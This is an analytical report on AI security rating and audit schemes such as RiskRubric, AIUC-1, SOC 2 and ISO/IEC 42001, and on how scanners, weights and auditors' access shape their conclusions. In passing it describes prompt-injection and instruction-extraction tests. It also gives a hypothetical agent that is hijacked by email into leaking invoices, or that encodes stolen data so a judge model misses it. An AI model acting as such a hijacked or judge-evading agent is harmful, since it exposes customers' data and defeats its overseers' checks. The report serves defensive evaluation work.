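Each pillar consists of smaller measures called indicators. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes three of them. For direct prompt injection (S1), the scanner sends adversarial prompts and saves the transcripts in which the model ignored its restrictions or revealed its hidden instructions. For misinformation (SF2), it compares the model's answers with trusted references. For leakage of personal information (P1), it probes for personal data and labels any leaks by severity.

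The transcripts are more useful to a buyer than the grade, because they show whether a successful attack matters. For example, leaking hidden instructions does little harm if they contain only a greeting. At launch, though, Sima offered only the report cards and promised detailed test logs in the following months.

Gal Moyal of Noma told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the scanner covers 125 risk behaviours, generates thousands of adversarial prompts per model and uses automated judges. The launch material mentions only about 200 prompts. Spread evenly over 125 behaviours, 200 prompts would test each one once or twice. Two failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, since an attack that works 78% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing twice in a row. With 2,000 prompts, each behaviour would get 16 attempts, and 16 failures would exclude success rates above about 17%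 by the same 5% standard. The pillar score is much steadier because it averages over many behaviours, but a buyer worried about one particular behaviour needs to know how many times the scanner tested it.

Sources also differ on how often the scanner ran. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes daily scoring, while Sima describes monthly scoring. Moyal describes a full re-evaluation every month and an extra scan whenever the engine detects a new model version. He concludes that the scores "always reflect current security posture", which seems too strong, because the engine could miss the silent updates that Abraham and Bucknall described.

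### The first results

*Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) reports that models' total scores ranged from 47 to 94 in September 2025, with a median of 81. Of the models, 54% got an A or a B, and a cluster between 50 and 67 got a C or a D. The post suggests that companies set a minimum total score for procurement, such as 75.

It also reports that models with strong security scores almost always had strong safety scores, and suggests that safety may be a by-product of good security. That could be true, but the scores may also match because the two pillars use similar tests. The security tests include jailbreaks, and the safety tests use adversarial prompts to try to get past content filters. A model that resists one set will probably resist the other, even if its developer did nothing specific about safety. If so, the two pillars partly measure the same thing, and the total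 score counts it twice.

Outsiders interviewed by ReversingLabs raised other problems. John Carberry of the security firm Xcape warned that developers could optimise a model for a high score without fixing its underlying flaws. Moyal's point about diverse, generated attacks partly answers this, because a developer can't simply memorise them. But a developer could still train a model against that style of attack, and CAISI's experience with newly written attacks suggests such training might not help much against a different style. Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions expected vendors to dispute their scores once the rankings became influential. Arnault Chazareix of GitGuardian thought RiskRubric was probably better than what most people do now, "which is nothing".

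### Version 2: more targets and more scanners

Catteddu gives two main reasons for the new version. First, a single scanner offers only one viewpoint, can fail entirely and limits how many products CSA can rate. Second, companies now deploy models together with MCP servers and agents, which version 1 didn't test.

Version 2 has a separate set of tests for each of these three "service types". The scanner tests a model by sending it hostile and ordinary prompts, and an agent by giving it whole tasks. For an MCP server, it examines the tools that the server offers and how easily someone could abuse them. PointGuard AI, one of the new scanner partners, lists some of the indicators for MCP servers:

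- whether the description of each tool matches what the tool does
- who provides the server
- whether the tools run reliably
- whether the server's software components are trustworthy
- whether the server has known vulnerabilities
- whether its code contains passwords or keys
- whether its responses expose data

A scanner that only reads code and one that also runs it could report different findings on the same indicator. For example, in the server that lets the email agent look up orders, a scanner can search the code for passwords without running anything. To find out whether "look up order" also copies the customer's address to an outside server, it may have to call the tool and watch the network traffic.

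The first three partners are Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk. PointGuard AI has been testing more than 20,000 public MCP servers and plans to contribute the results. Tumeryk, whose chief executive co-authored the version 2 concept paper, has a scanner for models, agents and other AI services. According to CIO Influence's *Tumeryk Partners with Cloud Security Alliance, Co-Authors Industry AI Risk Framework*, the scanner tests about a dozen kinds of risk, including prompt injection, privacy leakage and agents overstepping their limits.

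Ratings for agents may not arrive at the same time as those for MCP servers. Catteddu includes both, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), a press release from the same day, lists only MCP servers as added coverage.

CSA planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter of 2026 but had probably not done so by late November. On 19 November, seven weeks after the quarter ended, Catteddu's announcement still described the launch as upcoming. On 24 November, the web page of the CSAI Foundation, the non-profit that CSA set up for its AI work, listed new programmes and publications but didn't mention RiskRubric. It would be strange for both pages to omit a launch, though organisations often leave old pages unedited.

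Tumeryk opened a beta of its own RiskRubric v2 assessment service in June. A seller may therefore be able to show a buyer a "RiskRubric v2" score from one scanner before any platform exists to compare it with other scanners' scores.

### Five conditions for joining

Catteddu lists five conditions that a scanner must meet to take part.

| Condition | Number attached |
|---|---|
| Implement the indicator set for at least one service type | One service type, but no minimum number of tests |
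| Keep raw test artifacts for audit | None, so no retention period |
| Declare which version of the methodology it implements | None needed |
| Disclose when a score is for a product of the scanner's operator or an affiliate | None, so no ownership share that makes a company an "affiliate" |
| Give stable scores when it re-tests the same target | None; the wording is "within reasonable bounds" |

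**Indicators.** The first condition requires every scanner for MCP servers to check the same indicators, which makes their scores roughly comparable. But a scanner that sends two prompts per indicator and one that sends two thousand could both claim to implement the set. And since a partner needs to cover only one service type, having three partners doesn't mean that each product will get three ratings.

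Raw artifacts would include the prompts, the responses and the judge's verdicts. An auditor can use these to check the verdicts without repeating the tests, which is valuable because the model may have changed since. The condition would be stronger with a minimum retention period, say two years, and a rule on who may see the files.

Declaring the version of CSA's methodology is easy to do and to check, but it doesn't cover changes to the scanner itself. A scanning company could rewrite all its attack prompts and keep declaring the same methodology version, even though its scores might move a lot. A buyer comparing scores from two dates also needs the scanner's own version number.

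**Disclosure.** Companies may rate their own products as long as they disclose it.

**Stability.** This is the condition that most needs a number, and choosing one takes some care. Suppose a scanner sends 200 attack prompts, each with an independent 20% chance of success, and subtracts the percentage of successes from 100 to get a security score. The score will average 80, but two runs on an unchanged model will differ by more than five points about one time in five. A five-point limit would often fail this scanner through bad luck alone. With 2,000 prompts, a gap of more than five points would almost never happen. So a limit on the gap between runs makes sense only together with a minimum number of prompts. (In practice some prompts nearly always work and others nearly never do, so a scanner that reuses its prompts would usually vary less than this.)

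CSA would also have to choose a target that stays the same, such as a model with downloadable weights on fixed hardware.

None of the five conditions requires a scanner to be accurate. A scanner could miss a third of successful attacks and still meet all five, and its results might be very stable if it missed the same attacks every time. CSA could build test targets with known weaknesses and add a sixth condition that each scanner find a minimum share of those weaknesses. It would also need targets without weaknesses to measure false alarms.

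### From attacks to a score

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes a measure of residual risk, the risk that remains with a system's safeguards in place. The inputs are impact, likelihood and attack success rates. CSA then weights the results and normalises them to a common scale.

Impact is how much harm an attack does if it works. Likelihood presumably means how likely someone is to try the attack, since the success rate is a separate input. A simplified calculation for the email agent shows how the inputs could fit together. Its numbers and formula are invented, and CSA's own formula may combine the inputs differently.

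| Attack | Impact (1 to 4) | Likelihood | Success rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a customer's invoices to a stranger | 4 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Make the agent write a rude reply | 1 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.40 |

Here risk is the product of the three inputs, and the total is 0.60. If both attacks always succeeded, the total would be 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0 = 3. One way to normalise is to compare the actual risk with this maximum:

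score = 100 × (1 − 0.60 / 3) = 80

Another way is to compare the agent's risk of 0.60 with that of the riskiest agent rated so far. If that agent had a risk of 1.0, the score would be 100 × (1 − 0.60 / 1.0) = 40. The test results are the same in both cases, so a score means little unless the reader knows what 0 and 100 stand for.

The score also depends on which attacks the scanner runs. Suppose it adds a third attack, with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 1, that never works. The actual risk is still 0.60, but the maximum rises to 6, and the first method now gives 90. A scanning company could raise its customers' scores by adding serious-sounding attacks that always fail. This is a good reason for CSA to standardize the indicator set, and also a reason to standardize how difficult the attacks must be.

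The judge's errors also affect the score. The judge from the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would report success rates of 17% and 38% instead of 10% and 40%, and the agent would score 76 instead of 80.

In the table, the rude reply counts for twice as much risk as the stolen invoices, which few buyers would agree with. Multiplication produces this result. Snyk's *Why We Rebuilt Evo AI Model Risk Scoring* explains the effect for the security company's own score, which multiplies impact by a likelihood based on the attack success rate. A catastrophic attack therefore scores lower if it rarely succeeds. Snyk regards this as a strength because the score highlights attacks that both succeed often and do real damage.

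Other scanners add scores instead of multiplying them. Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* describes a sum of several components, starting with up to four points for impact. Data theft gets four points, and minor content problems get one. If such a scanner added up to four more points for the success rate, the stolen invoices would get 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 and the rude reply 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, so the order would reverse. Adding suits a buyer who needs to avoid even one disaster. Multiplying is better for estimating total losses over many attacks, if the impact scale is realistic. A scale from 1 to 4 is probably unrealistic, since a data breach can cost thousands of times as much as a rude email.

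### What the weights do

CSA changed the pillar weights in version 2. It dropped reputation because that pillar mixed up a vendor's track record with its model's behaviour. The replacement, excessive agency, measures whether a system stays within its intended scope. The table applies both sets of weights to an invented product.

| Pillar | Weight in v1 | Weight in v2 | Product's score | Points in v1 | Points in v2 |
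|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 60 | 9.00 | 9.6 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 85 | 17.00 | 13.6 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 55 | 13.75 | 11.0 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 80 | 16.00 | 12.8 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 75 | 11.25 | 12.0 |
| Reputation | 5% | – | 90 | 4.50 | – |
| Excessive agency | – | 16% | 40 | – | 6.4 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | | **71.5** | **65.4** |

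The product's score falls by 6.1 points even though the product hasn't changed. A buyer who requires a score of at least 70 would accept it under version 1 and reject it under version 2. The new pillar, excessive agency, causes the whole drop. If the product had scored 90 on that pillar, as it did on reputation, its total would have risen to 73.4.

Small changes in weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an open model scores 90 on transparency and 60 on security, a closed model scores 40 and 95, and they tie on everything else. The closed model leads by 1.25 points with version 1's weights, and the open model leads by 1 point with version 2's. Neither lead means much. A buyer who cares mainly about attacks should choose the closed model, and one who needs to know about the training data should choose the open one.

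A bigger problem is that a weighted average lets good scores make up for a terrible one. Security has the largest weight in version 2, but if the product's security score fell 50 points, from 55 to 5, its total would fall only 10, from 65.4 to 55.4. Both totals are in the band that got a C or a D in 2025, so the grade would fall by one letter at most if CSA keeps those boundaries. A product with 0 on security and 100 on everything else would total 80, which would easily pass the suggested minimum of 75 and come within a point of the 2025 median.

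Version 2 lists privilege abuse and authorisation failures under excessive agency, but most security teams would count them as security problems. The security and excessive agency pillars together make up 36% of the total, compared with 25% for security in version 1, so the change isn't simply a downgrade of security. An agent that strangers can hijack would probably lose points on both pillars.

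The published weights may also not apply to every product, because Catteddu says version 2 will tune the scoring to each service type. MCP servers seem to need this, since PointGuard AI says their indicators cover transparency, reliability, security, privacy and excessive agency, but not safety. If CSA dropped safety for these servers and scaled up the other weights in proportion, security would count for 20/84, or about 24%, and the other four pillars for about 19% each. A server and an agent that both scored 70 would then have been scored on different sets of pillars.

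The simplest way for buyers to protect themselves is to set a minimum score for each pillar that matters, with or without a minimum total. Carberry suggests, for example, that a company use no model that scores below a B on security or privacy. Such rules are possible because RiskRubric scores each pillar separately, and these scores are probably the most useful part of its report cards.

### What the number of scanners shows

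Version 2 will give each score a confidence index based on how many distinct scanners contributed to it. Other things being equal, more scanners are better, because one company's bug or blind spot distorts the score less when two others have tested the same product. But a count leaves out several things that should affect a buyer's confidence.

The most obvious problem is that an average and a count don't show whether the scanners agree. For example, three scanners might give one agent 66, 65 and 65, and another 90, 65 and 41. Both agents average 65.3 from three scanners. The first result is fairly convincing, while the second suggests that something went wrong, or that one scanner found a serious weakness the others missed. An index based only on the count would be the same for both. Printing the lowest and highest scores next to the average would show the difference and take almost no extra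 work.

Scores that agree can also be wrong, because scanners can share the same flaw. Suppose all three use the same language model as a judge, and it fails to detect a leak when the agent encodes the stolen text. Each scanner could then trick the agent into leaking encoded invoices but record the attack as failed. The three scores would match closely and all be too high.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much such shared mistakes cost. If *n* scanners are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then their average is only as precise as that of this many independent scanners:

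effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, three scanners are worth 1.5 independent ones. At 0.8, they are worth about 1.15, so the second and third add very little. Adding more scanners doesn't solve the problem, because at a correlation of 0.5, ten are worth 1.8 independent ones and no number would be worth more than 2.

The errors of RiskRubric's scanners are probably somewhat correlated, since CSA requires all of them to use the same indicators. If the indicators leave out a type of attack, every scanner can miss it. CSA can't avoid this entirely, because the scores wouldn't be comparable without shared indicators. It could ask the companies to differ in everything else, with each writing its own prompts and no two using the same judge. But companies often draw on the same public collections of attacks, and only a few leading language models are available as judges.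 The index could therefore count two scanners with the same judge as less than two.

Scanners may also have tested different versions of an agent. If one company tested it in March and another in June, and the seller updated it in between, only the June test covers the current version, so counting both overstates the evidence about that version.

The count may also depend on popularity, because companies have more reason to scan a famous model than an obscure MCP server. The famous model could therefore get a higher confidence index even if its results were harder to interpret.

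Averaging is a poor way to treat some disagreements between scanners. If one scanner has a transcript showing that it stole invoices from the email agent, the agent is vulnerable, even if two others failed to steal them. The two failures suggest that the attack is hard to find. PointGuard AI says that RiskRubric can aggregate the scanners' assessments but doesn't give a rule for doing so. If the three scanners gave the agent security scores of 20, 80 and 80, the average would be a respectable 60. A better report would keep the average for comparing products and list every confirmed attack separately, with the name of the scanner that found it.

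## Engaging an assessment firm for certification or audit

A scanner's score gives a buyer little information about the organisation behind the email agent, so a seller that wants to show more hires an assessment firm. The usual steps are to set the scope, choose the criteria and the firm, agree on access, test, report, fix the problems found and retest. A poor choice at any step tends to show in the report.

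### From scope to retest

The seller and the firm first write down what the firm will examine. At this stage, the audit firm Sensiba defines the product, identifies the people responsible for it and reviews its architecture. For the email agent, the scope could be the model alone, the agent with its mailbox and order database, or the seller's whole AI operation. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the audit firm Schellman, suggests starting with the agents that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. A seller that wanted an easy certificate would instead submit a simple agent, such as one that only answers questions about opening hours. The report would then describe the wrong product, or name the right one but leave out its tools, data sources and version.

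The criteria are the requirements the firm will check. The main options differ in what they cover. According to the AI vendor Fini, a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a service company's controls over six to twelve months, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, and an AIUC-1 certificate covers the agent itself. If the seller chooses criteria that don't fit the buyer's question, the report can show a pass on every requirement and still be useless to the buyer. For example, a buyer worried about hijacked agents would learn little from evidence that the seller holds regular management reviews.

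When choosing a firm, the seller should check that the firm's accreditation covers this scheme and that the assigned team has attacked AI agents before. An inexperienced team usually produces a report that would fit any software company. It might have pages on passwords, backups and staff training but only one line on prompt injection.

The contract should list what the firm may see and use, such as a test copy of the agent, the code and the logs, and which staff it may interview. In a SOC 2 report, the accountant describes how they tested each control. "Inquired" means they asked somebody, "inspected" means they looked at a record, and "reperformed" means they carried out the control again themselves. If nearly every test is an inquiry, either the seller gave little access or the firm made little use of it.

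The firm has to decide how many records to sample. Suppose the seller's rule is that a named employee approves every refund, and that 50 of last year's 1,000 refunds had no approval. A random sample of 25 refunds would have a 27% chance of missing all 50, while a sample of 60 would have only a 4% chance. The firm could write "no exceptions" in both cases, so the report should give the sample size. The firm also has to decide whether to test the live agent or a copy. A copy is safer to attack, but if its mail tool is switched off, the test shows little about whether the real agent would send a stranger an invoice.

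A good report gives the product version, the date or period, the tests, the failures and the reasons for the conclusion. If the seller agrees in advance that the firm will write only a short letter, a reader can't tell whether the agent passed easily or passed only after the firm accepted an excuse for each failure.

The seller then fixes the problems, and the firm tests again. Suppose 12 of 300 attacks worked, and the seller added a filter that blocks those 12 texts. If the firm repeated the same 300 attacks, none would succeed, but new ones might still work about 4% of the time. The retest therefore needs new attacks of the same kinds as well as the old ones. A table that marks every finding "closed" without describing the retest suggests that the firm accepted the seller's word or reran only the old attacks.

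### AIUC-1 and the joint offering with SOC 2

AIUC-1 belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that also sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC accredits the audit firms, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. The audit firm collects evidence and writes the report.

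*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from BSI, the British standards and certification body, offers an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Under this division of labour, BSI's name on the paperwork doesn't necessarily mean that its staff tested the agent by attacking it.

According to Schellman, after scoping, AIUC looks for gaps and helps the company close them. It then tests the agent in production for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls, and the full audit comes last. Schellman says the process typically takes four to eight weeks. Fin cites AIUC's estimate of five to ten weeks for most organisations. Fin also says that companies fix the weaknesses found in testing before they receive the final report.

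The company repairs its agent before the final report, so the certificate describes the repaired version. This is reasonable because that is the version on sale. But a company whose agent had forty weaknesses can get the same certificate as one whose agent had two, even though the first company is probably more likely to introduce new weaknesses in its next update. Including the first round of results in the report would show how many weaknesses each agent had before repairs.

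According to Sensiba, the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. The number of tests seems to vary, though. CFO Dive reports that KPMG's aIQ Capture platform went through more than 900 technical tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Each test may contain several prompts, which would reconcile the two figures.

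The 900 tests covered at least four subjects, including hallucinations and prompt injection. If a fifth of them, 180, had been independent prompt-injection attempts and all had failed, we could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 1.7%. The actual result is weaker, because a system with "no critical or major vulnerabilities" could still have allowed attacks that the testers considered minor.

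Some AIUC-1 controls require testing the agent and others don't, even within the same domain. Zeltser points out that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains that depend on judgement. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists other safety controls that require a company to have third parties test for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months.

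Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data flows to include in the scope. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so two certificates from the same year may be based on different requirements.

According to Fin, a certified company gets a certificate, a badge and an audit report with the test results. The badge is public, but the buyer usually has to ask the seller for the report. Zeltser says that the certificate reflects only the last annual audit and that the results of the quarterly retests are separate evidence.

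At least six companies held the certificate by late 2026. Besides KPMG and Fin, CFO Dive names the coding companies Lovable and Cursor. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) adds Fieldguide, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) adds the finance software company BlackLine. The true number is probably higher, since this count includes only companies whose certificates made the news.

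Fieldguide also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. SOC 2 covers general security matters that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves out. For the email agent, a SOC 2 examination could show whether former employees lose their access to the agent's instructions, while AIUC-1's tests could show whether a stranger can override those instructions by email.

The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, is developing a product that pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1. It announced the partnership with AIUC on 19 October 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the product as a combined assurance for AI agents. It is still in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy reports that the full launch is expected in early 2027. The AICPA is also revising the criteria that accountants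 use in SOC 2 examinations, with comments open until mid-January, so the SOC 2 part, which looks settled, may change too.

Combining a SOC 2 Type 2 examination with AIUC-1 tests creates a problem with dates. The examination covers six to twelve months, during which the seller may have released dozens of versions of the agent. The AIUC-1 tests apply to the version that was running when AIUC tested it. If the seller gave the agent permission to issue refunds in month nine, the accountant's evidence from the first eight months concerns a less dangerous product. A combined report should therefore give the period of the SOC 2 examination, the version and date of the AIUC-1 tests, and any major changes in between.

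### ISO/IEC 42001, STAR for AI and HITRUST

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from a certification body that has audited how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for these bodies. According to ISO, it builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) lists the subjects the standard covers, including impartiality, auditor competence, outsourcing and defining an audit's scope.

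ANAB, a US accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. BSI didn't announce the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules for certification bodies, until July 2025, so these early accreditations can't have been based on the published rules. A buyer who receives a certificate from that period can ask whether the certification body has since been assessed against ISO/IEC 42006.

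The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors mainly read documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they check whether it does what the documents describe. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the certificate is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A surveillance audit consists of document reviews and meetings. It takes a third as long as the initial audit and lasts from two days to five or more, depending on how many people are in scope.

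That description doesn't include attacking an agent, so the auditors could approve the seller's process for assessing injection risk without sending the email agent a hostile message. An annual schedule suits this kind of evidence because a company's procedures change more slowly than its prompts and models.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessors examine | A service company's controls | A particular agent and the controls around it | An organisation's management of AI |
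| Who does the work | An accounting firm | AIUC tests, and an audit firm reviews evidence | An accredited certification body |
| Adversarial tests of the agent | Not a standard part | Yes | Not a standard part |
| Timing | Covers 6 to 12 months | Yearly audit, tests at least every three months | Three-year certificate, yearly surveillance |
| What the buyer can get | The accountant's report | Certificate, report and test results | Certificate |

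The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme accepts both self-assessments and outside audits. A self-assessment relies only on the seller's word, but detailed questionnaire answers give the buyer specific claims to verify and make it harder for the seller to say later that there was a misunderstanding.

The Cloud Security Alliance also recognises organisations with AIUC-1 certificates in its STAR Registry and gives them a "Trustmark" to display. A listing can therefore rest on the seller's own answers, an audit, or another scheme's certificate and tests, so saying that a product is "in the STAR Registry" means almost nothing without specifying which of these applies.

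HITRUST, a certification organisation best known in US healthcare, also offers an AI security certification. Accounting firms use its framework too. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* lists HITRUST among the frameworks against which KPMG gives assurance on AI systems. An accounting firm's opinion that a system meets a framework differs from a certificate issued by the framework's owner. A seller that mentions HITRUST should be able to produce the certificate or opinion and show who signed it and whether it covers the AI system or only the company's general security.

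### How access limits the conclusion

When an assessor checks whether a stranger can get the email agent to send out a customer's invoices, the strongest conclusion they can justify depends on what access they have to the agent.

| What the assessor can use | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Code, configuration, logs, staff and a working copy of the agent | In build 118, every route to the mail server passes through the runtime's check. The check made no errors in 200 direct calls, and the mail server's log has no unexplained messages. |
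| Documents, staff and the public interface | The seller has described such a check, several employees gave matching accounts of it, and 300 attacks caused no visible leak. |
| Documents and staff only | The check would probably work if the seller built it as described. |
| Public interface only | 300 attacks caused no visible leak. |

In the second row, unlike the first, the assessor cannot check the safeguard itself. Matching accounts from staff are some evidence that it exists, particularly if the assessor interviews them separately. But several people can sincerely describe a safeguard without knowing that an engineer has switched it off.

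The last two rows have different weaknesses. Documents and interviews can tell the assessor how the seller would respond to a leak, but not how the agent behaves. Testing through the interface shows how the agent behaves, but not why. The 300 attacks may have failed because the runtime blocked them, because the model happened to ignore them, or because the seller had disconnected the order database from the test account. If the runtime blocked them, the next attack will probably fail too. If the model ignored them, the next one could easily succeed. If the database was disconnected, the test showed nothing.

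An assessor who can use only the interface may also miss successful attacks. If an attack makes the agent send invoices to an address the assessor controls, the assessor can count the invoices that arrive. But if a tool copies order data to someone else's server, the assessor sees only the agent's reply about a delivery date.

The assessor's access is often the hardest thing to negotiate. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check whether their proprietary software is secure and reliable. A small seller can show the assessor its own code and logs, but if it rents its model from a large developer, it probably can't show how that developer trained the model or when the model last changed.

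### Audits of frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable models, also hire outside assessors. These assessors check, among other things, whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether the developer's safeguards would prevent that, and whether a thief could steal the model. Developers usually don't commission this work to reassure one customer about one product.

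*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier AI developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work. In robustness assessment, they examine the same safety claims with their own methods, including attacks they design. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff, for example in biology.

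A developer that writes "outside experts tested our model" could mean any of these functions, and readers of a brief public summary can't tell which unless the summary names it. Supplementation supports a safety claim least because, as the Forum acknowledges, it is less about evaluating such claims than about helping with the developer's own assessments.

Different forms of confirmation catch different mistakes. Assessors can repeat the developer's tests. The Forum says this often reveals coding errors, biased scoring or surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. They can instead review the method and ask, for example, whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. Such a review can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. In a holistic review, assessors follow the developer's argument from the results to the decision to release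 the model and look for unstated assumptions and weak steps. A reviewer who sees only the argument may well approve it even if the results are wrong.

Repeating a test also doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete half of all tasks of some kind, and the model completes 45 of the 100 the developer tried. If the 100 tasks are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 36% to 55%, so the model may already be above the threshold. Running the same tasks again would reveal mistakes and random variation between runs, but not whether those tasks happened to be unusually hard. For that, the assessor needs new tasks, which is a reason to combine confirmation with a robustness assessment when a model's result is near a threshold. The Forum also thinks robustness work may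 be useful for such models.

The Forum's report mostly concerns tests of models and their safeguards, and it leaves the timing and depth of outside work to developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose broader audits that cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft and how its managers make safety decisions. They object that developers can now substantially influence when assessors work, what they examine and what they publish.

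A developer knows best when a model is ready for a useful test, and assessors who start too early will waste time on a version nobody will use. But a developer that controls the scope can keep assessors away from its weakest area without lying. If the assessors can at least state publicly what they asked to see and didn't get, readers can judge for themselves.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how strong an audit is. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more fully. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

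Auditors assume less at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, the top level, and only at AAL-4 can they rule out that the company materially deceived them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered both levels technically and organisationally out of reach. A careful auditor today would therefore have to state that the conclusions hold only if the company didn't seriously mislead the audit team, a caveat that few companies would want to publish.

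They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Subjects that change slowly, such as management, would get periodic deep reviews, while software would monitor those that change quickly, such as a model's public interface. For the email agent, a finding might be valid only for build 118 with its four current tools, and adding a fifth would suspend the finding until someone tested the new tool.

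Developers have a legitimate reason to restrict access, because every outsider with access to a model's internals gives thieves another way to steal it. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix that sets six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, against seven kinds of security risk. The risks include theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that continues after it should have ended. The matrix covers only closed models. Google supported the project.

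The matrix is more useful in a negotiation than a general dispute about openness, because each risk has its own remedy. For example, login details that expire on the last day of the assessment reduce the risk of lingering access without weakening the test. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Those auditors can examine it fully, and the rest of the team relies on their account.

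Timing also affects access. Hurel and colleagues note that assessments before release typically use checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. If the developer keeps training the model or changes its filters afterwards, the published report describes a system customers never use. Developers can reduce this problem by giving assessors the final version for a shorter second round, and the report should identify both versions.

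### Judging an assessor's competence

An assessor of AI agents must know how to attack a language model, read code and logs, and tell whether an organisation follows its own rules. Few people can do all of this, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms without enough expertise subcontract or form consortia. Assessing frontier models also requires knowledge of subjects like biology and cyberwarfare. The Frontier Model Forum describes the field as young, with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure work, and says the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

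Accreditation gives some evidence of competence. AIUC-1's accreditation includes a witness audit, in which an accreditor watches the firm conduct a real audit. This is better evidence than the firm's manual, but the firm may be less careful in later audits. Sensiba obtained provisional accreditation while its witness audit was still under way. Sensiba named Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other members of AIUC-1's "auditor ecosystem".

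CREST, an industry body that accredits security-testing firms, introduced standards for AI-enabled penetration testing on 28 July 2026. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as an optional addition to CREST's existing accreditation, meant for firms that use AI in their work. In a CREST report from March, 69% of security providers said they had integrated AI into their daily services. No firm had the new accreditation on launch day, but CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, expected the first firm to receive it within a month.

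The standards cover whether testers use AI responsibly and securely, for example when searching a company's network for weaknesses. A firm could meet them without ever having tested an AI agent, though the name may suggest otherwise. The accreditation is still relevant to the seller of the email agent, because a testing firm could leak the seller's code and customer records by pasting them into a badly configured AI tool. CREST can also act on complaints about accredited firms through its existing disciplinary process, which it can't do under a voluntary charter.

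CSA could use planted weaknesses to check scanners, and the same method would work for audit firms. A scheme owner could give every firm it accredits the same practice agent and publish how many of the planted weaknesses each firm found.

### What it costs a small developer

The published figures are mostly about time, and they allow a rough estimate of the audit days needed for ISO/IEC 42001. If a surveillance audit lasts two to five days and takes a third as long as the first audit, the first audit lasts six to 15 days. One first audit and two surveillance audits would then take 10 to 25 days over the three-year certification cycle.

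At an invented rate of $2,000 a day, that would cost between $20,000 and $50,000. A ten-person company would be near the lower end, because the duration depends on the number of people in scope. If its annual sales were $500,000, it would spend 4% of them. A company with annual sales of $50 million paying the full $50,000 would spend 0.1%. Neither figure includes the time the company's own staff spend writing the missing policies, collecting evidence and attending the meetings. In a ten-person company, these are probably the same people who build the product.

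AIUC-1 takes less time at the start, but each quarterly round of tests may reveal problems to fix. Quarterly testing suits an agent that changes every week. It is harder to justify for a small company whose agent has changed once since spring, unless the price of a retest depends on how much the agent has changed.

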